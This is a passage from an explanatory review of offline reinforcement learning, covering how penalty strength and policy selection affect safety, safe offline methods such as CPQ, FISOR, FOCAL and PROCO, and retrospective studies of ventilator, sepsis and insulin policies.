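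An exact KL penalty or support limit rules out hard braking, while a squared-distance penalty or a model-based method may permit it. But if the log contains no emergencies, the state is also unfamiliar, and a penalty that acts only at logged states doesn't control what the policy does there. The policy will probably brake gently, since that is what it learned in the most similar situations.

A log of uneventful driving contains few bad examples to copy, but also few examples of how to escape trouble. Methods that adjust the penalty by state don't resolve this tension in choosing data, because they hold the policy closest to the log in states where drivers acted alike. That is right if the drivers acted alike because the alternatives were dangerous, as in the maze's hallways, but wrong if they did so only because no emergency occurred.

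The experiments above provide little direct evidence on how often this happens, because they measure return. When a walking robot falls, it loses reward and may also cause harm, and return alone can't separate the two. Tests that introduce emergencies absent from the log and count the resulting harm separately from return would be more informative.

### Choosing the penalty strength

In the merging example, a KL penalty with price $\lambda$ per nat gives these shares of smooth merges:

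| $\lambda$ | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth merges | 5.3% | 13.1% | 75.2% | 99.8% |

Suppose instead that the critic is wrong and the smooth merge leads to crashes. The shares stay the same, because they depend only on the critic's estimates and the log's frequencies. The calculation therefore can't show whether the best setting is 1 or less or as high as possible, since that depends on whether the critic is right.

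In *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, Choi, Cho and Hong (2026) trained TD3+BC on nine simulated-robot tasks with a wide range of penalty strengths, and scores fell as the penalty weakened. The average score was 66.6 with strong penalties, 41.9 with intermediate ones and 19.3 with weak ones. Across the same three groups, the share of combinations of task and penalty strength that scored below 20 rose from zero to 28% and then 67%.

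Choi and colleagues make the results less sensitive to this choice by training a chain of four policies. The first stays close to the logged behavior, and each later one stays close to the one before it. Only the last policy acts after training, while the first supplies the actions for the critic's targets. The chain averaged 69.1, 79.9 and 41.4 over the same three ranges. The comparison somewhat favors the chain, because the researchers set the boundaries between the ranges after seeing where each method did well. Anchoring all the later policies to the first one did slightly better on average, so the benefit may not come from moving the anchor at each step.

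Stronger penalties don't always keep a policy closer to the data. Lin and colleagues varied CQL's penalty weight on a task with two cubes. The policy's actions were closest to the cloned policy's at a weight of 2, but success peaked at 10. Above 10, success declined and the actions didn't get any closer. They suggest that a very heavy penalty lowers all values together, so the critic's values can no longer separate good actions from bad.

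Good settings also vary from task to task. In *Flow Actor-Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the penalty on the policy ranges from 0.0003 to 10. Researchers commonly choose such values by running the trained policies in the simulator and keeping the setting that performs best. *ReBRAC-v2* (2026), for example, tries 16 combinations of settings per D4RL dataset and acknowledges that this is "not fully offline model selection".

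Offline learning was supposed to ensure one kind of safety, that training harms nobody because it uses only a log. Trying 16 policies on a real road to find a good penalty undermines this, because it exposes people to the bad ones. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, argue that papers should state how many policies they tried this way. When they compared ten methods at equal numbers of trials, none was consistently best across nine datasets.

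A few trials can also be misleading when choosing a policy. Among policies trained on medium Hopper data, Jackson and colleagues found a group with mediocre average scores but higher best scores than the reliably good policies. A simulated selection process became more likely to prefer a policy from this group as it ran each policy's first test episode. This is bad for safety because it favors a policy that is sometimes excellent over one that is dependable.

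Policies can be selected without trials, but the methods are limited. The simplest is to rely on the critic's value estimates. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of when to hold buses at stops to keep them evenly spaced, ranks policies by their average value under the critic at the end of training, which was good enough to find a policy that worked well. In general this is risky, because a weak penalty inflates the critic's values, and the most overrated policy may rank first.

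Another approach, off-policy evaluation, uses the log to estimate a new policy's return. Its methods have their own settings, which people usually tune with online trials, according to *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025). That paper proposes TOReL, which chooses settings from the log alone. TOReL worked particularly well with ReBRAC, a refined version of TD3+BC, and an online search needed many trials to match it.

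Offline selection can reject a policy that does badly in situations the log covers, but it can't reliably evaluate actions missing from the log, which are the ones a weaker penalty allows. It can measure how close a policy stays to the logged behavior, for example by the share of its actions that lie far from any logged one. A cautious developer could limit that share and accept the lower return. In the two-cube task, the closest policy would have been the one with a weight of 2, with a lower success rate.

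### When the price is fair

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that guarantees for non-pessimistic methods require the log to cover every policy under consideration, whereas a pessimistic method can compete with a good policy as long as the log covers that one. The drawback of pessimism, according to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), is that the policy avoids poorly covered regions even where the true value might be high.

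Results from Ni and colleagues suggest that the usefulness of conservatism depends on the data. Their penalty-free method was among the best on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and 5 of 7 with medium quality and moderate coverage, but on only 3 of 15 narrow datasets of medium quality. Adding an uncertainty penalty nearly doubled its score on the medium Hopper data, from 54.2 to 105.8. Averaged over 12 tasks, a mild penalty made almost no difference (80.4 against 80.1), while the heaviest lowered the score to 57.4.

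The potential harm matters as much as the data. Suppose a smooth merge gains 10 points when it goes well and a crash loses 1,000. The maneuver is worthwhile only if it causes a crash less than about once in 100 attempts. If the log includes 1,000 merges, 20 of them were smooth. Even if all 20 went well, the crash rate could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 smooth merges without a crash, or a log of roughly 15,000 merges. Until then, it is reasonable to give up most of the 9.8-point improvement.

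That calculation assumes hesitating is safe. If hesitating drivers sometimes get hit from behind, the log's usual behavior also carries a crash risk, and the developer has to compare the two risks.

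## Do explicit safety terms solve the problem?

A cost signal marks which of the recorded drivers' actions did harm, but it doesn't cover other actions. A critic has to estimate the cost of those, and these estimates fail in the same way as estimates of reward.

### A cost estimate also fails on untried actions

The *cost critic*, $Q_c(s,a)$, estimates the total future cost of an action and learns from Bellman targets, as the reward critic does. Suppose the cost limit is 10, and the log contains two actions in some state, with future costs of 8 and 12. An unlogged swerve has a true future cost of 40, but the critic estimates it at 3. A policy that only has to keep estimated cost under the limit may then swerve, and one that minimizes estimated cost will.

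Optimization favors actions whose reward is overestimated by the reward critic or whose cost is underestimated by the cost critic, and both errors are harmful. Suppose the cost limit is 10, ten unlogged actions each have a true cost of 20, and the cost critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. Each action then has a 16% chance of appearing to be under the limit, and there is an 82% chance that at least one does.

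Methods with cost labels therefore still need some form of closeness or pessimism. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (Tao, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) applies pessimism to both cost and reward. It uses a model of the logged data to generate unsafe and out-of-distribution actions, then trains one critic to overestimate the cost of these actions and another to underestimate their reward.

### Treating unfamiliar actions as unsafe

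Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), from Xu and colleagues, makes closeness to the logged data part of the safety constraint. It treats out-of-distribution actions as violations rather than penalizing the policy's distance from the data, so a single cost limit rules out both harmful and unfamiliar actions. Li and colleagues found that pessimistic methods implicitly impose a similar constraint, which CPQ makes explicit.

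To recognize OOD actions, CPQ first trains a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each logged action into a short random code and reconstructs the action from it. Training keeps the codes of ordinary logged actions close to a standard bell curve. If an action's code departs from that curve by more than a set KL divergence, CPQ counts the action as OOD. The cost critic then minimizes

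$$\mathbb{E}_{D}\big[(Q_c(s,a)-y_c)^2\big] - \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big],$$

where $y_c$ is its Bellman target and $\nu$ supplies the OOD actions among those the policy proposes. The second term raises their estimated cost. CPQ increases $\alpha$ until their average estimate exceeds 1.5 times the limit $l$, so the swerve's estimate would rise from 3 to about 15.

The reward critic uses the target

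$$r + \gamma\,\mathbb{1}\big[Q_c(s',a')\le l\big]\,Q_r(s',a'),$$

which replaces the future reward with zero if the next action is too costly or too unfamiliar. The policy maximizes the reward estimate with the same filter. Zero is a pessimistic value here because Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. If the reward included large penalties, as many driving rewards do, zero could be higher than the value of driving normally, and the filter would make forbidden actions attractive.

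Xu and colleagues prove that a large enough $\alpha$ raises the estimated cost of every OOD action above the limit. However, the theorem assumes that the behavior policy takes each of these actions with nonzero probability, so it covers rare actions but not ones the policy never takes.

CPQ was tested on three simulated robots, with cost defined as the torque applied to their joints because high torque wears out motors. Half of each dataset came from a safe policy with low reward and half from an unsafe policy with high reward. CPQ stayed within the cost limit and earned more reward than a policy cloned from the safe half of the data, and more than BCQ and BEAR with cost multipliers. BEAR had separate multipliers for cost and divergence, which rose in turn as training alternated between enforcing the two constraints.

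Later comparisons are much less favorable to CPQ. In the tests of FOCAL described below, CPQ's average cost was 11.5 times the limit in Safety Gymnasium and 5.3 times the limit in BulletSafetyGym. In MetaDrive its cost was safe, at 0.24 times the limit, but its normalized reward was −0.06, which is below the score of 0 assigned to the worst run in the log.

### States from which harm is still avoidable

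A limit on total cost allows violations as long as their total stays within the limit. Many applications need a stricter rule, under which the policy never enters a state where harm is unavoidable. The car in the earlier example needs 25 meters to stop and can't steer around the obstacle. At 30 meters, its state is *feasible*, meaning that some way of acting avoids every future violation. At 20 meters, the state is infeasible because the car can no longer avoid a collision, even though the cost signal is still zero.

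FISOR (Zheng et al., 2024) estimates from logged data which states are feasible. Its policy maximizes reward in feasible states and minimizes future violations in infeasible ones. FISOR trains a diffusion policy by weighted imitation. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (November 2026) introduces FOCAL, which keeps the two goals but replaces the diffusion policy with a faster autoencoder.

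Both methods rely on a *hazard critic*. Let $h(s)$ be −1 in a state without a violation and 25 in a state with one. The hazard value of a state is the worst $h$ that the best policy would still encounter:

$$V_h(s) = \min_\pi \max_t h(s_t).$$

The state is feasible if this value is zero or less. The critic learns it from logged steps with the target

$$(1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma\max\{h(s), V_h(s')\}.$$

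Taking the minimum over all actions would again include the swerve, whose hazard is underestimated. FISOR and FOCAL therefore reverse the asymmetric loss from IQL, which pushes $V_h$ toward the lowest hazard among logged actions. Whether a state counts as feasible then depends on what was logged. If the recorded drivers only braked gently, the critic should rate a state 40 meters from the obstacle as infeasible.

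FOCAL trains the policy's action $\hat a$ to minimize one of two losses, depending on whether the hazard critic rates both the logged state and the logged action $a$ as feasible or both as infeasible:

$$\text{feasible: } \|a-\hat a\|^2 - \lambda_r Q_r(s,\hat a), \qquad \text{infeasible: } \|a-\hat a\|^2 + \lambda_h Q_h(s,\hat a).$$

The squared term is the imitation penalty from TD3+BC. If the critic rates the state as feasible but the logged action as unsafe, FOCAL discards the example, so the policy stays close only to the remaining logged examples. When deployed, FOCAL generates 16 candidate actions, drops those with a positive hazard estimate, and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If none remain, it takes the candidate with the lowest hazard estimate.

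The threshold at zero still allows some risk of violation. Suppose an action causes an immediate violation with probability $p$ and is otherwise perfectly safe. With FOCAL's discount factor of 0.99, the target averages $-1 + 25.74p$, which is negative for any $p$ below 3.9%. A maneuver that causes a crash 3% of the time therefore counts as feasible.

The lopsided loss can also make the opposite mistake and judge a feasible state hopeless. Imagine a state where half of the recorded drivers braked safely and half drove on into a certain collision. The state is feasible, because a safe action exists. But at FOCAL's setting of 0.9, the estimate is about 1.6, and it falls below zero only if at least 73% of the drivers braked. FOCAL then discards the braking examples as inconsistent, because they show safe actions in a supposedly hopeless state. It trains on the drivers who crashed, with a correction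 toward lower hazard. This is an extreme case, and on the one task where the researchers measured such discarded examples, they were under 5% of the data and made little difference. But it shows that imitation and the cost signal can conflict even within a single loss.

### Low cost and almost no reward

FOCAL stayed within the cost limit (10 in Safety Gymnasium, 5 elsewhere) on all 26 DSRL tasks in its comparison, and so did FISOR. Some of the results, as normalized reward and normalized cost:

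| Task | Cloning, all runs | CPQ | FISOR | FOCAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarButton1 | 0.01 / 6.19 | 0.22 / 40.06 | −0.02 / 0.26 | −0.01 / 0.72 |
| CarButton2 | −0.10 / 4.47 | 0.08 / 19.03 | 0.01 / 0.58 | 0.00 / 0.91 |
| CarGoal1 | 0.35 / 1.54 | 0.33 / 4.93 | 0.49 / 0.83 | 0.61 / 0.80 |
| CarGoal2 | 0.22 / 3.30 | 0.10 / 6.31 | 0.06 / 0.33 | 0.21 / 0.65 |
| Hopper, speed limit | 0.78 / 14.27 | 0.25 / 15.02 | 0.14 / 0.55 | 0.83 / 0.00 |
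| Safety Gymnasium, 9 tasks | 0.49 / 7.67 | 0.05 / 11.51 | 0.33 / 0.39 | 0.47 / 0.39 |
| BulletSafetyGym, 8 tasks | 0.72 / 10.58 | 0.32 / 5.28 | 0.39 / 0.10 | 0.54 / 0.17 |
| MetaDrive, 9 tasks | 0.40 / 3.21 | −0.06 / 0.24 | 0.36 / 0.25 | 0.35 / 0.70 |

The most impressive result is on Hopper, where FOCAL earned more reward than the cloned policy without breaking the speed limit, so safety did not reduce reward on this task.

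The results are very different on the Button tasks, in which a car-like robot has to reach buttons among hazards. FOCAL's cost was within the limit, but its reward only matched that of the worst run in the log. A robot that barely moved would probably do about as well. No method in the comparison scored above 0.23 on either task, and every method that scored above 0.01 exceeded the cost limit. FOCAL's results still count as successes if tasks are judged only by whether the cost is acceptable.

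The averages also hide differences between training runs. On CarGoal2, FOCAL's cost was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10 over three runs. Costs cannot be negative, so one of the three policies must have had a cost of about 1.9, nearly twice the limit, and the other two must have been near zero.

Results from different papers are hard to combine, and the choice of cost limit is only part of the reason. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a limit of 10 on every task. On the task where a four-legged robot runs down a corridor, they report a normalized cost of 0.76 for FISOR, or 7.6 units per run. The FOCAL comparison uses a limit of 5 and reports 0.03, or 0.15 units per run. FISOR's reward is 0.45 in both. This fiftyfold difference in cost per run is larger than most of the differences between methods.

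### Starting from a safe behavior policy

Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026), in *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, require the behavior policy to be safe. They argue that the constraints in BCQ, BEAR, CQL, TD3+BC and IQL "do not imply safety", because standard offline learning allows the log to contain unsafe states and doesn't guarantee that the learned policy stays in a safe region.

They therefore assume a behavior policy whose runs never leave a set of safe states. It can be a mediocre policy, but it has to vary its actions enough to explore that set. It may come from a hand-built controller or from imitation of a log without violations. The critic then learns with the target

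$$r + \gamma\lambda\ln\sum_{a}\tilde\pi_b(a|s')\,\exp\big(Q(s',a)/\lambda\big),$$

and the final policy is the usual KL-regularized one, with $\tilde\pi_b$ as the reference policy. The safety comes from the assumption about the behavior policy, which the mathematics can't check.

The method also weakens that assumption slightly. With discrete actions, $\tilde\pi_b$ is a smoothed behavior policy that gives every action some probability to keep the divergence finite. Lim and colleagues point out that smoothing doesn't affect data collection, which uses the original policy. But the final policy is built from the smoothed one, so, like a policy based on a fitted model of the log, it can take an action that the behavior policy never takes if the critic overrates that action enough.

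The experiments use two small problems, each with five random seeds. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a 16-square grid with holes. The new method and ordinary Q-learning both did better than the behavior policy that supplied their data, and the new method learned faster and more steadily. Ordinary Q-learning overestimated values near the holes because its data included no falls.

In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole upright. With discrete actions, the new method reached the best possible return, while most standard offline methods failed or were unstable. Lim and colleagues measured safety by how far the pole tilted, and among policies with the top return, theirs let the pole tilt least. In the setting closest to real offline learning, where actions were continuous and the behavior policy had to be estimated from a log, the method performed poorly and its value estimates were no longer accurate.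 CartPole also rewards keeping the pole up, so it can't show what happens when reward and safety conflict.

### When the log contains no violations

A hazard critic learns which states are dangerous from recorded violations, but a carefully collected log may contain none. If an operator stops a robot just before each collision, the last recorded state is harmless, even though the robot would have hit the obstacle a moment later. Because $h(s) = -1$ everywhere in the log, the critic learns that every state is feasible, and the policy maximizes reward everywhere.

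In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested this on 17 Safety Gymnasium tasks. They removed the unsafe data from each log but kept states from which a violation was close or unavoidable. They trained FISOR, two other safe offline algorithms (CAPS and LSPC) and a behavior-cloned policy. Their method, PROCO, generates the missing costs and can be added to any of the three algorithms. The table gives the average reward, the average cost and the number of tasks within the cost limit of 10.

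| Method | Violation-free log | Tasks within limit | With PROCO | Tasks within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.36 / 4.44 | 0 of 17 | – | – |
| FISOR | 0.50 / 10.70 | 0 of 17 | 0.14 / 0.60 | 15 of 17 |
| CAPS | 0.38 / 4.96 | 1 of 17 | 0.11 / 0.69 | 12 of 17 |
| LSPC | 0.38 / 6.99 | 2 of 17 | 0.19 / 1.44 | 8 of 17 |

Cloning a log with no violations produced a policy that incurred about 44 cost units per run. In DSRL's own tests, clones of safe runs mostly stayed within the limit. The results probably differ because those tests removed whole runs with high costs, while the logs here still include the approaches to violations. A clone that copies an approach has no recorded example of what to do next.

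FISOR did more than twice as badly as the clone. Without violations to learn from, its safety mechanism had no effect, leaving a method that pursues reward more effectively than imitation does.

PROCO needs a written description of the constraint, such as "don't touch the obstacles". It works in three steps:

1. A language model turns the description into a program that assigns costs to states. Its instructions ask for a stricter rule than the description, so that states near a violation also count as unsafe. The program has to flag all of up to 100 known unsafe examples and an acceptable share of the safe ones. Otherwise the language model gets feedback and tries again.
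2. Several networks learn from the log to predict the next state. Starting from logged states, the policy then acts for a few steps inside these models with some random noise. PROCO keeps only the imagined runs that end up violating the rule.
3. The hazard critic trains on the log and the imagined runs together, using the most dangerous of the models' predictions. The reward critic and the policy train on the log alone.

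The stricter rule compensates for the models' errors, which accumulate with every predicted step. If the cost starts two meters from an obstacle, a shorter imagined run is enough to reveal the danger. Removing the models or the stricter rule made the policies clearly less safe. When the researchers also used the imagined runs to train the reward critic and the policy, safety stayed high but reward dropped significantly, which supports keeping the policy itself close to real data.

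The improvement in safety came with a large drop in FISOR's average reward, from 0.50 to 0.14. PROCO also covers only hazards that someone has described in words. It assigns no cost to a danger missing from the description, either in the log or in the imagined runs.

A log with few violations may be much better than one with no violations. For three of the speed-limit tasks, FOCAL was retrained on the 20% of runs with the lowest cost. These runs still had average costs of 10 to 19 units, but FOCAL's cost was zero on all three tasks. However, its reward fell from 0.83 to 0.27 on Hopper and from 0.81 to 0.46 on the four-legged robot.

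### Filters that check each action

Another approach leaves the policy alone and corrects its actions as it runs. Tayal, Tayal and colleagues (2025), in *V-OCBF*, learn a *barrier function* $B(s)$ that is positive where the system can stay safe and negative where it can't. Someone first has to supply a function $\ell(s)$ that is negative in unsafe states, such as the distance to an obstacle minus its radius. The barrier follows from the rule that a state is only as safe as the best state reachable from it:

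$$B(s) = \min\big\{\ell(s),\; \max_a B(s')\big\}.$$

The method again replaces the maximum with an asymmetric loss over logged steps, so it never evaluates actions outside the log during training. When the policy proposes an action, the filter changes it only as much as needed to keep $B$ from falling too fast as $B$ nears zero. Calculating that change requires a model of the system's dynamics, which the method also learns from the log.

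With an exact barrier and an exact model, the filter would guarantee safety from one step to the next. Learned barriers and models have errors, and Tayal and colleagues say their barrier is not a verified certificate.

Monotone Viability Learning (MoViL), from Wang and Zhang, finds the feasible region layer by layer. Layer 0 contains all states without a violation. Each later layer keeps only the states from which some action leads into the previous layer, so layer 20 contains states that can stay safe for at least 20 steps. A network learns to classify states as inside or outside each layer, which avoids FISOR's somewhat arbitrary threshold at zero. In a simulated car problem with a known answer, FISOR wrongly rejected 5.5% of the feasible states and MoViL 0.6%. But MoViL accepted 0.4% of the infeasible states, while FISOR accepted none.

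MoViL's feasible region also depends on the log. It generally includes a state only if at least 10% of the actions taken there lead to safety. If steering onto the verge is the only escape and drivers did it once in ten thousand times, MoViL will usually classify the state as infeasible.

### Separating closeness from the cost signal

The cleanest evidence that the cost signal improves safety comes from adding a filter to an unchanged policy. In a simulated vehicle obstacle-avoidance task, Tayal and colleagues' cloned policy completed 48.9% of its runs safely. With the V-OCBF filter, the same policy completed 98.3% safely, and its reward more than doubled. Staying close to a mixed log therefore accounted for little of the final safety.

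In a second test from the same work, the researchers trained another barrier using the learned model, which can predict the results of actions missing from the logged data. The share of unsafe runs rose from 1.7% to 5.4%. Restricting the safety estimate to logged actions thus seems to have prevented about two-thirds of the remaining failures.

Wang and Zhang ran a similar comparison on the eight BulletSafetyGym tasks. MoViL's underlying policy is a clone of high-reward runs with costs of at most 10. Alone, this clone had an average cost close to the limit. The full method, which checks each action and replaces those it rejects, reduced the average cost to 0.04 but lost some reward. Always taking the candidate action with the lowest predicted cost led to higher cost and lower reward than the full method. The clone's training runs were selected using cost labels, so its results can't be credited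 solely to staying close to the data.

The contributions are harder to separate for FOCAL because every ablation keeps the imitation term. One ablation varies how closely the candidate actions cluster around the most typical logged behavior. Tighter clustering didn't reliably help, and on a simulated drone task it raised the cost from 0.80 to 1.33. The cost was lowest, at 0.58, when clustering was tightened only in states that the hazard critic placed near the feasibility boundary.

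The hazard critic is often wrong. On three tasks, it classified the action as safe in 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that came before a violation. Later actions may have caused some of these violations, but the error rates are too high for the critic to be the only safeguard.

Imitation can also add risk when the log includes unsafe actions. PROCO's safety cost rose moderately as Xue and colleagues gradually returned the unsafe data to the logs, even though that data should have helped the hazard critic. They suggest that the imitation term was pulling the policy toward the unsafe actions.

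None of these experiments measures protection against unlabeled hazards, because the cost used to score each policy covers the same kinds of harm as the training labels or written rule. MetaDrive would allow a direct test, since its cost includes both collisions and leaving the road. Researchers could train a method with only the off-road labels, vary the strength of the imitation term, and count the collisions.

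## What has been found in medicine and industrial control?

Hospitals and industrial plants seem well suited to an implicit safety mechanism. Trained people made the logged decisions, and they probably avoided many actions because of the danger. But testing learned policies on patients or on equipment in use could do harm, so most of the evidence comes from old records and simulators. In the ventilator and sepsis studies, no learned policy treated a patient.

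### Ventilator settings, judged from hospital records

Staff who run a mechanical ventilator choose the tidal volume (the air in each breath), the pressure left in the lungs after breathing out (PEEP), and the share of oxygen. Kondrup, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Mechanical Ventilation Treatment Using Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to choose all three from the records of a Boston hospital. They used the first 72 hours of each patient's ventilation, in four-hour steps. Each setting had seven ranges, which gives 343 combinations. The reward was 1 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −1 otherwise, plus a small term for changes in a severity score. (As printed, the formula rewards a rising score, which means a sicker patient. This is probably a misprint.)

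One policy came from Double DQN, a standard form of Q-learning with nothing to keep the policy close to the logged data. The other, DeepVent, used the same code with CQL's penalty added.

| Setting | Usual practice | Double DQN | DeepVent |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEEP (cmH₂O) | Mostly 0–5 | Spread across the options, up to 15 | Mostly 0–5 |
| Tidal volume (ml per kg of ideal weight) | 4–8 | Often above 15 | Mostly 5–7.5 |
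| Oxygen share | Often 35–50% or above 55% | Often in ranges that physicians rarely used | Same ranges as physicians |

Tidal volumes above 15 ml/kg are associated with lung injury and death. The reward did not penalize them, yet CQL avoided them and Double DQN did not, which is good evidence for an implicit safety effect. Double DQN's average estimated value also exceeded 1, the highest possible return, and did so by more for patients with unusual measurements. DeepVent's estimates stayed below 1 for both groups. Kondrup and colleagues suggest that overestimation caused the unsafe recommendations, which is consistent with extrapolation error.

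However, the comparison adds up recommendations over all patients, so a policy could match the physicians' totals exactly while giving each patient the settings that suit someone else. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to the DeepVent study in *IntelliLung*. They trained policies on 12,572 patients from three American and European databases, and one policy's tidal volumes had nearly the same overall distribution as the clinicians'. They then measured how likely each choice was given the patient's state and the other settings. Tidal volume had a log-likelihood of −11.8 for IQL and −167.8 for EDAC, a method that penalizes disagreement among several critics. Lower values are further from the data.

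Yousuf and colleagues also tried a simple support constraint. Their six ventilator settings allow 26,880 combinations, but the CQL policy could choose only from the 1,870 that clinicians had used. This excludes combinations such as a very low tidal volume with very little oxygen, which could deprive the body of oxygen. But the list is the same for every patient, so a combination that suited one patient remains available for another whom it would harm.

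### Sicker patients get stronger treatment

Medical logs have another problem, called *confounding*. Doctors choose treatments based partly on things the record omits, such as how a patient looks, and those things also affect the outcome.

In a hypothetical example, 1,000 patients have identical records, but doctors at the bedside can see that half are gravely ill. A drug lowers the death rate in both groups, and doctors give it mainly to the gravely ill.

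| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravely ill | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Less ill | 100 | 8 (8%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| What the record shows | 500 | 168 (33.6%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

The drug helps everyone, but in the record it seems to nearly double the death rate. A critic trained on this record therefore recommends withholding the drug and predicts that 18% of patients will die without it. In fact 30% would die, compared with 25.8% under the doctors' treatment decisions.

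Staying close to the log doesn't prevent this. Doctors gave the drug in half of the logged cases and withheld it in the rest, so neither choice is out-of-distribution, and a policy of never giving the drug is only 0.69 nats from the logged behavior. A stronger penalty for departing from the log limits the damage but can't remove it. Even a policy that copied the log perfectly would give the drug to a random half of the patients, and 27% would die, because it lacks information the doctors had.

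The bias can also make a treatment look better than it is, for example if doctors withhold it from patients who are close to death. More data of the same kind doesn't remove the bias in either case. To remove it, the developer has to record the missing information or assign treatments at random.

Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026) discusses VentPilot, an offline-trained system that recommends ventilator settings and also takes account of intensive-care doctors' preferences. Patients whose care was closer to VentPilot's recommendations spent 5.0 more days off the ventilator in a Korean group of 283, and 3.1 more in an American group of 1,011. But nobody had assigned these patients to follow VentPilot, so easier cases may simply have received the settings it recommends. The comparison used weights to adjust for differences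 between patients, but weights can correct only for recorded differences.

### Why the closest policies are the easiest to check

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's results from logged data. Both of its main forms become less reliable as the policy differs more from the logged behavior.

*Importance weighting* gives more weight to logged patients whose treatment the new policy would have been likely to choose. For each decision, the new policy's probability of choosing the logged treatment is divided by the doctors' probability, and a patient's weight is the product of these ratios. Suppose 500 patients each had ten decisions, and the new policy always makes one particular choice at each. If the doctors made the same choice 90% of the time, about 174 patients would have received the policy's treatment at all ten decisions. If the doctors made it half the time, the expected number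 is 0.5, so the log probably contains no patient whose outcome shows how the policy would perform.

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, with fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. Every four hours, the policy chooses one of 25 dose combinations. A language model trained to imitate clinicians proposes eight candidates, and an IQL-style critic picks one, favoring candidates on which its two estimates agree. Choosing from eight proposals limits the policy's departure from the imitation model to about 1.2 nats. It also means that a treatment the model proposes once in 1,000 times can be chosen at most 0.8% of the time.

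The researchers tested several policies on the records of 500 other patients. The return was at most 1 if the patient survived and at least −1 if the patient died. The first estimate below combines importance weights with a fitted value model, and the second uses the value model alone. The *effective* number of patients is the number of equally weighted patients who would give as much information. The last column shows how often the policy's probability for the logged treatment differed from the clinicians' by a factor of more than 20.

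| Policy | Weighted estimate | Value model alone | Effective patients | Large differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.67 | 0.57 | 500 | 0% |
| Numerical clone of clinicians | −0.48 | 0.58 | 2.5 | 0.2% |
| Best of eight proposals | 0.88 | 0.69 | 1.9 | 47% |
| Critic's favorite of all 25 | 0.93 | 0.68 | 1.1 | 92% |
| Random doses | −1.50 | 0.40 | 1.0 | 0.8% |

The policy that chose from eight proposals beat the clinicians on both estimates, with a 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.30 for the weighted difference, but a single patient accounted for two-thirds of the final weight. The other rows also show that the weighted estimates can be unreliable. The value for random doses is below −1, which is impossible. The value for the clone would mean that most of its patients died, although it imitates doctors whose patients survived 85% of the time. The clone's small differences from the clinicians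 multiplied over the course of treatment, which made even plain imitation hard to evaluate.

The estimates also do not show a benefit from limiting the critic to eight proposals. Choosing its highest-rated action without that limit scored about the same. The clearest difference is in the last column, which measures closeness to the clinicians rather than safety.

At a second hospital, in Beijing, Pei and colleagues mixed every policy with a model of the local clinicians until each treatment's probability was between one-twentieth and 20 times its probability under that model. They also required a large enough effective sample size in a validation group. The evaluation was then much better supported, but the estimated improvement was only 0.06, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.17. The second test also covered only the blood-pressure drugs, so the smaller gain may not be due to the mixing.

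The other approach, *fitted Q evaluation*, trains a new critic to estimate the value of a fixed policy. It needs no weights, but the new critic is also prone to extrapolation error when the policy takes unlogged actions. Yousuf and colleagues used this method for their ventilator policies:

| Policy | Estimated value | Closeness to the data (log-likelihood) |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | −8.83 | – |
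| IQL | −6.90 | −0.38 |
| CQL | −5.42 | −28.53 |
| EDAC | −3.02 | −38.13 |

The estimates rise as the policies move away from the data. Either the policies further from the data treat patients better, or their estimates are more inflated, and the logged data can't be used to tell which. CQL's low closeness score may have little to do with CQL itself. Its policy produced ranges, which the researchers converted to exact values, and the same conversion lowered IQL's score from −0.38 to −35.99. Yousuf and colleagues consider IQL the most likely to be adopted because it differs least from what clinicians do.

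The same ambiguity affects *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, a retrospective study of drugs that remove excess fluid. The estimated benefit was especially large for the patients on whom the policy and the clinicians disagreed most. Doctors may treat these patients worst, but the records also contain the least evidence about how they would fare under the policy's alternative. By contrast, Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, found that standard IQL collapsed to behavior cloning on sepsis records, which makes the policy easier to defend but leaves little reason to deploy it.

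Off-policy evaluation also can't detect confounding. In the invented drug example, importance weighting would give an estimated death rate of 18% for withholding the drug, with an effective sample size of 500 from 1,000 patients. The estimate would be wrong even though every diagnostic looked normal.

### Insulin dosing and a simulated reactor

A simulator avoids these problems, to the extent that it is accurate, because it shows what happens when the policy acts. Emerson, Guy and McConville (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control*, tested BCQ, CQL and TD3+BC on 30 virtual patients with type 1 diabetes. They reported better glucose control with no increase in low blood sugar, the immediate danger of too much insulin.

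The choice of method can matter a lot here. *End-to-end Offline Reinforcement Learning for Glycemia Control* (2023) compared the same three methods in closed-loop tests, where each dose affects the next reading. The table shows the share of time blood sugar spent in each range.

| Method | Healthy range | Too low | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 70.4% | 3.9% | 25.7% |
| CQL | 57.8% | 9.9% | 32.3% |
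| TD3+BC | 74.4% | 2.7% | 22.9% |

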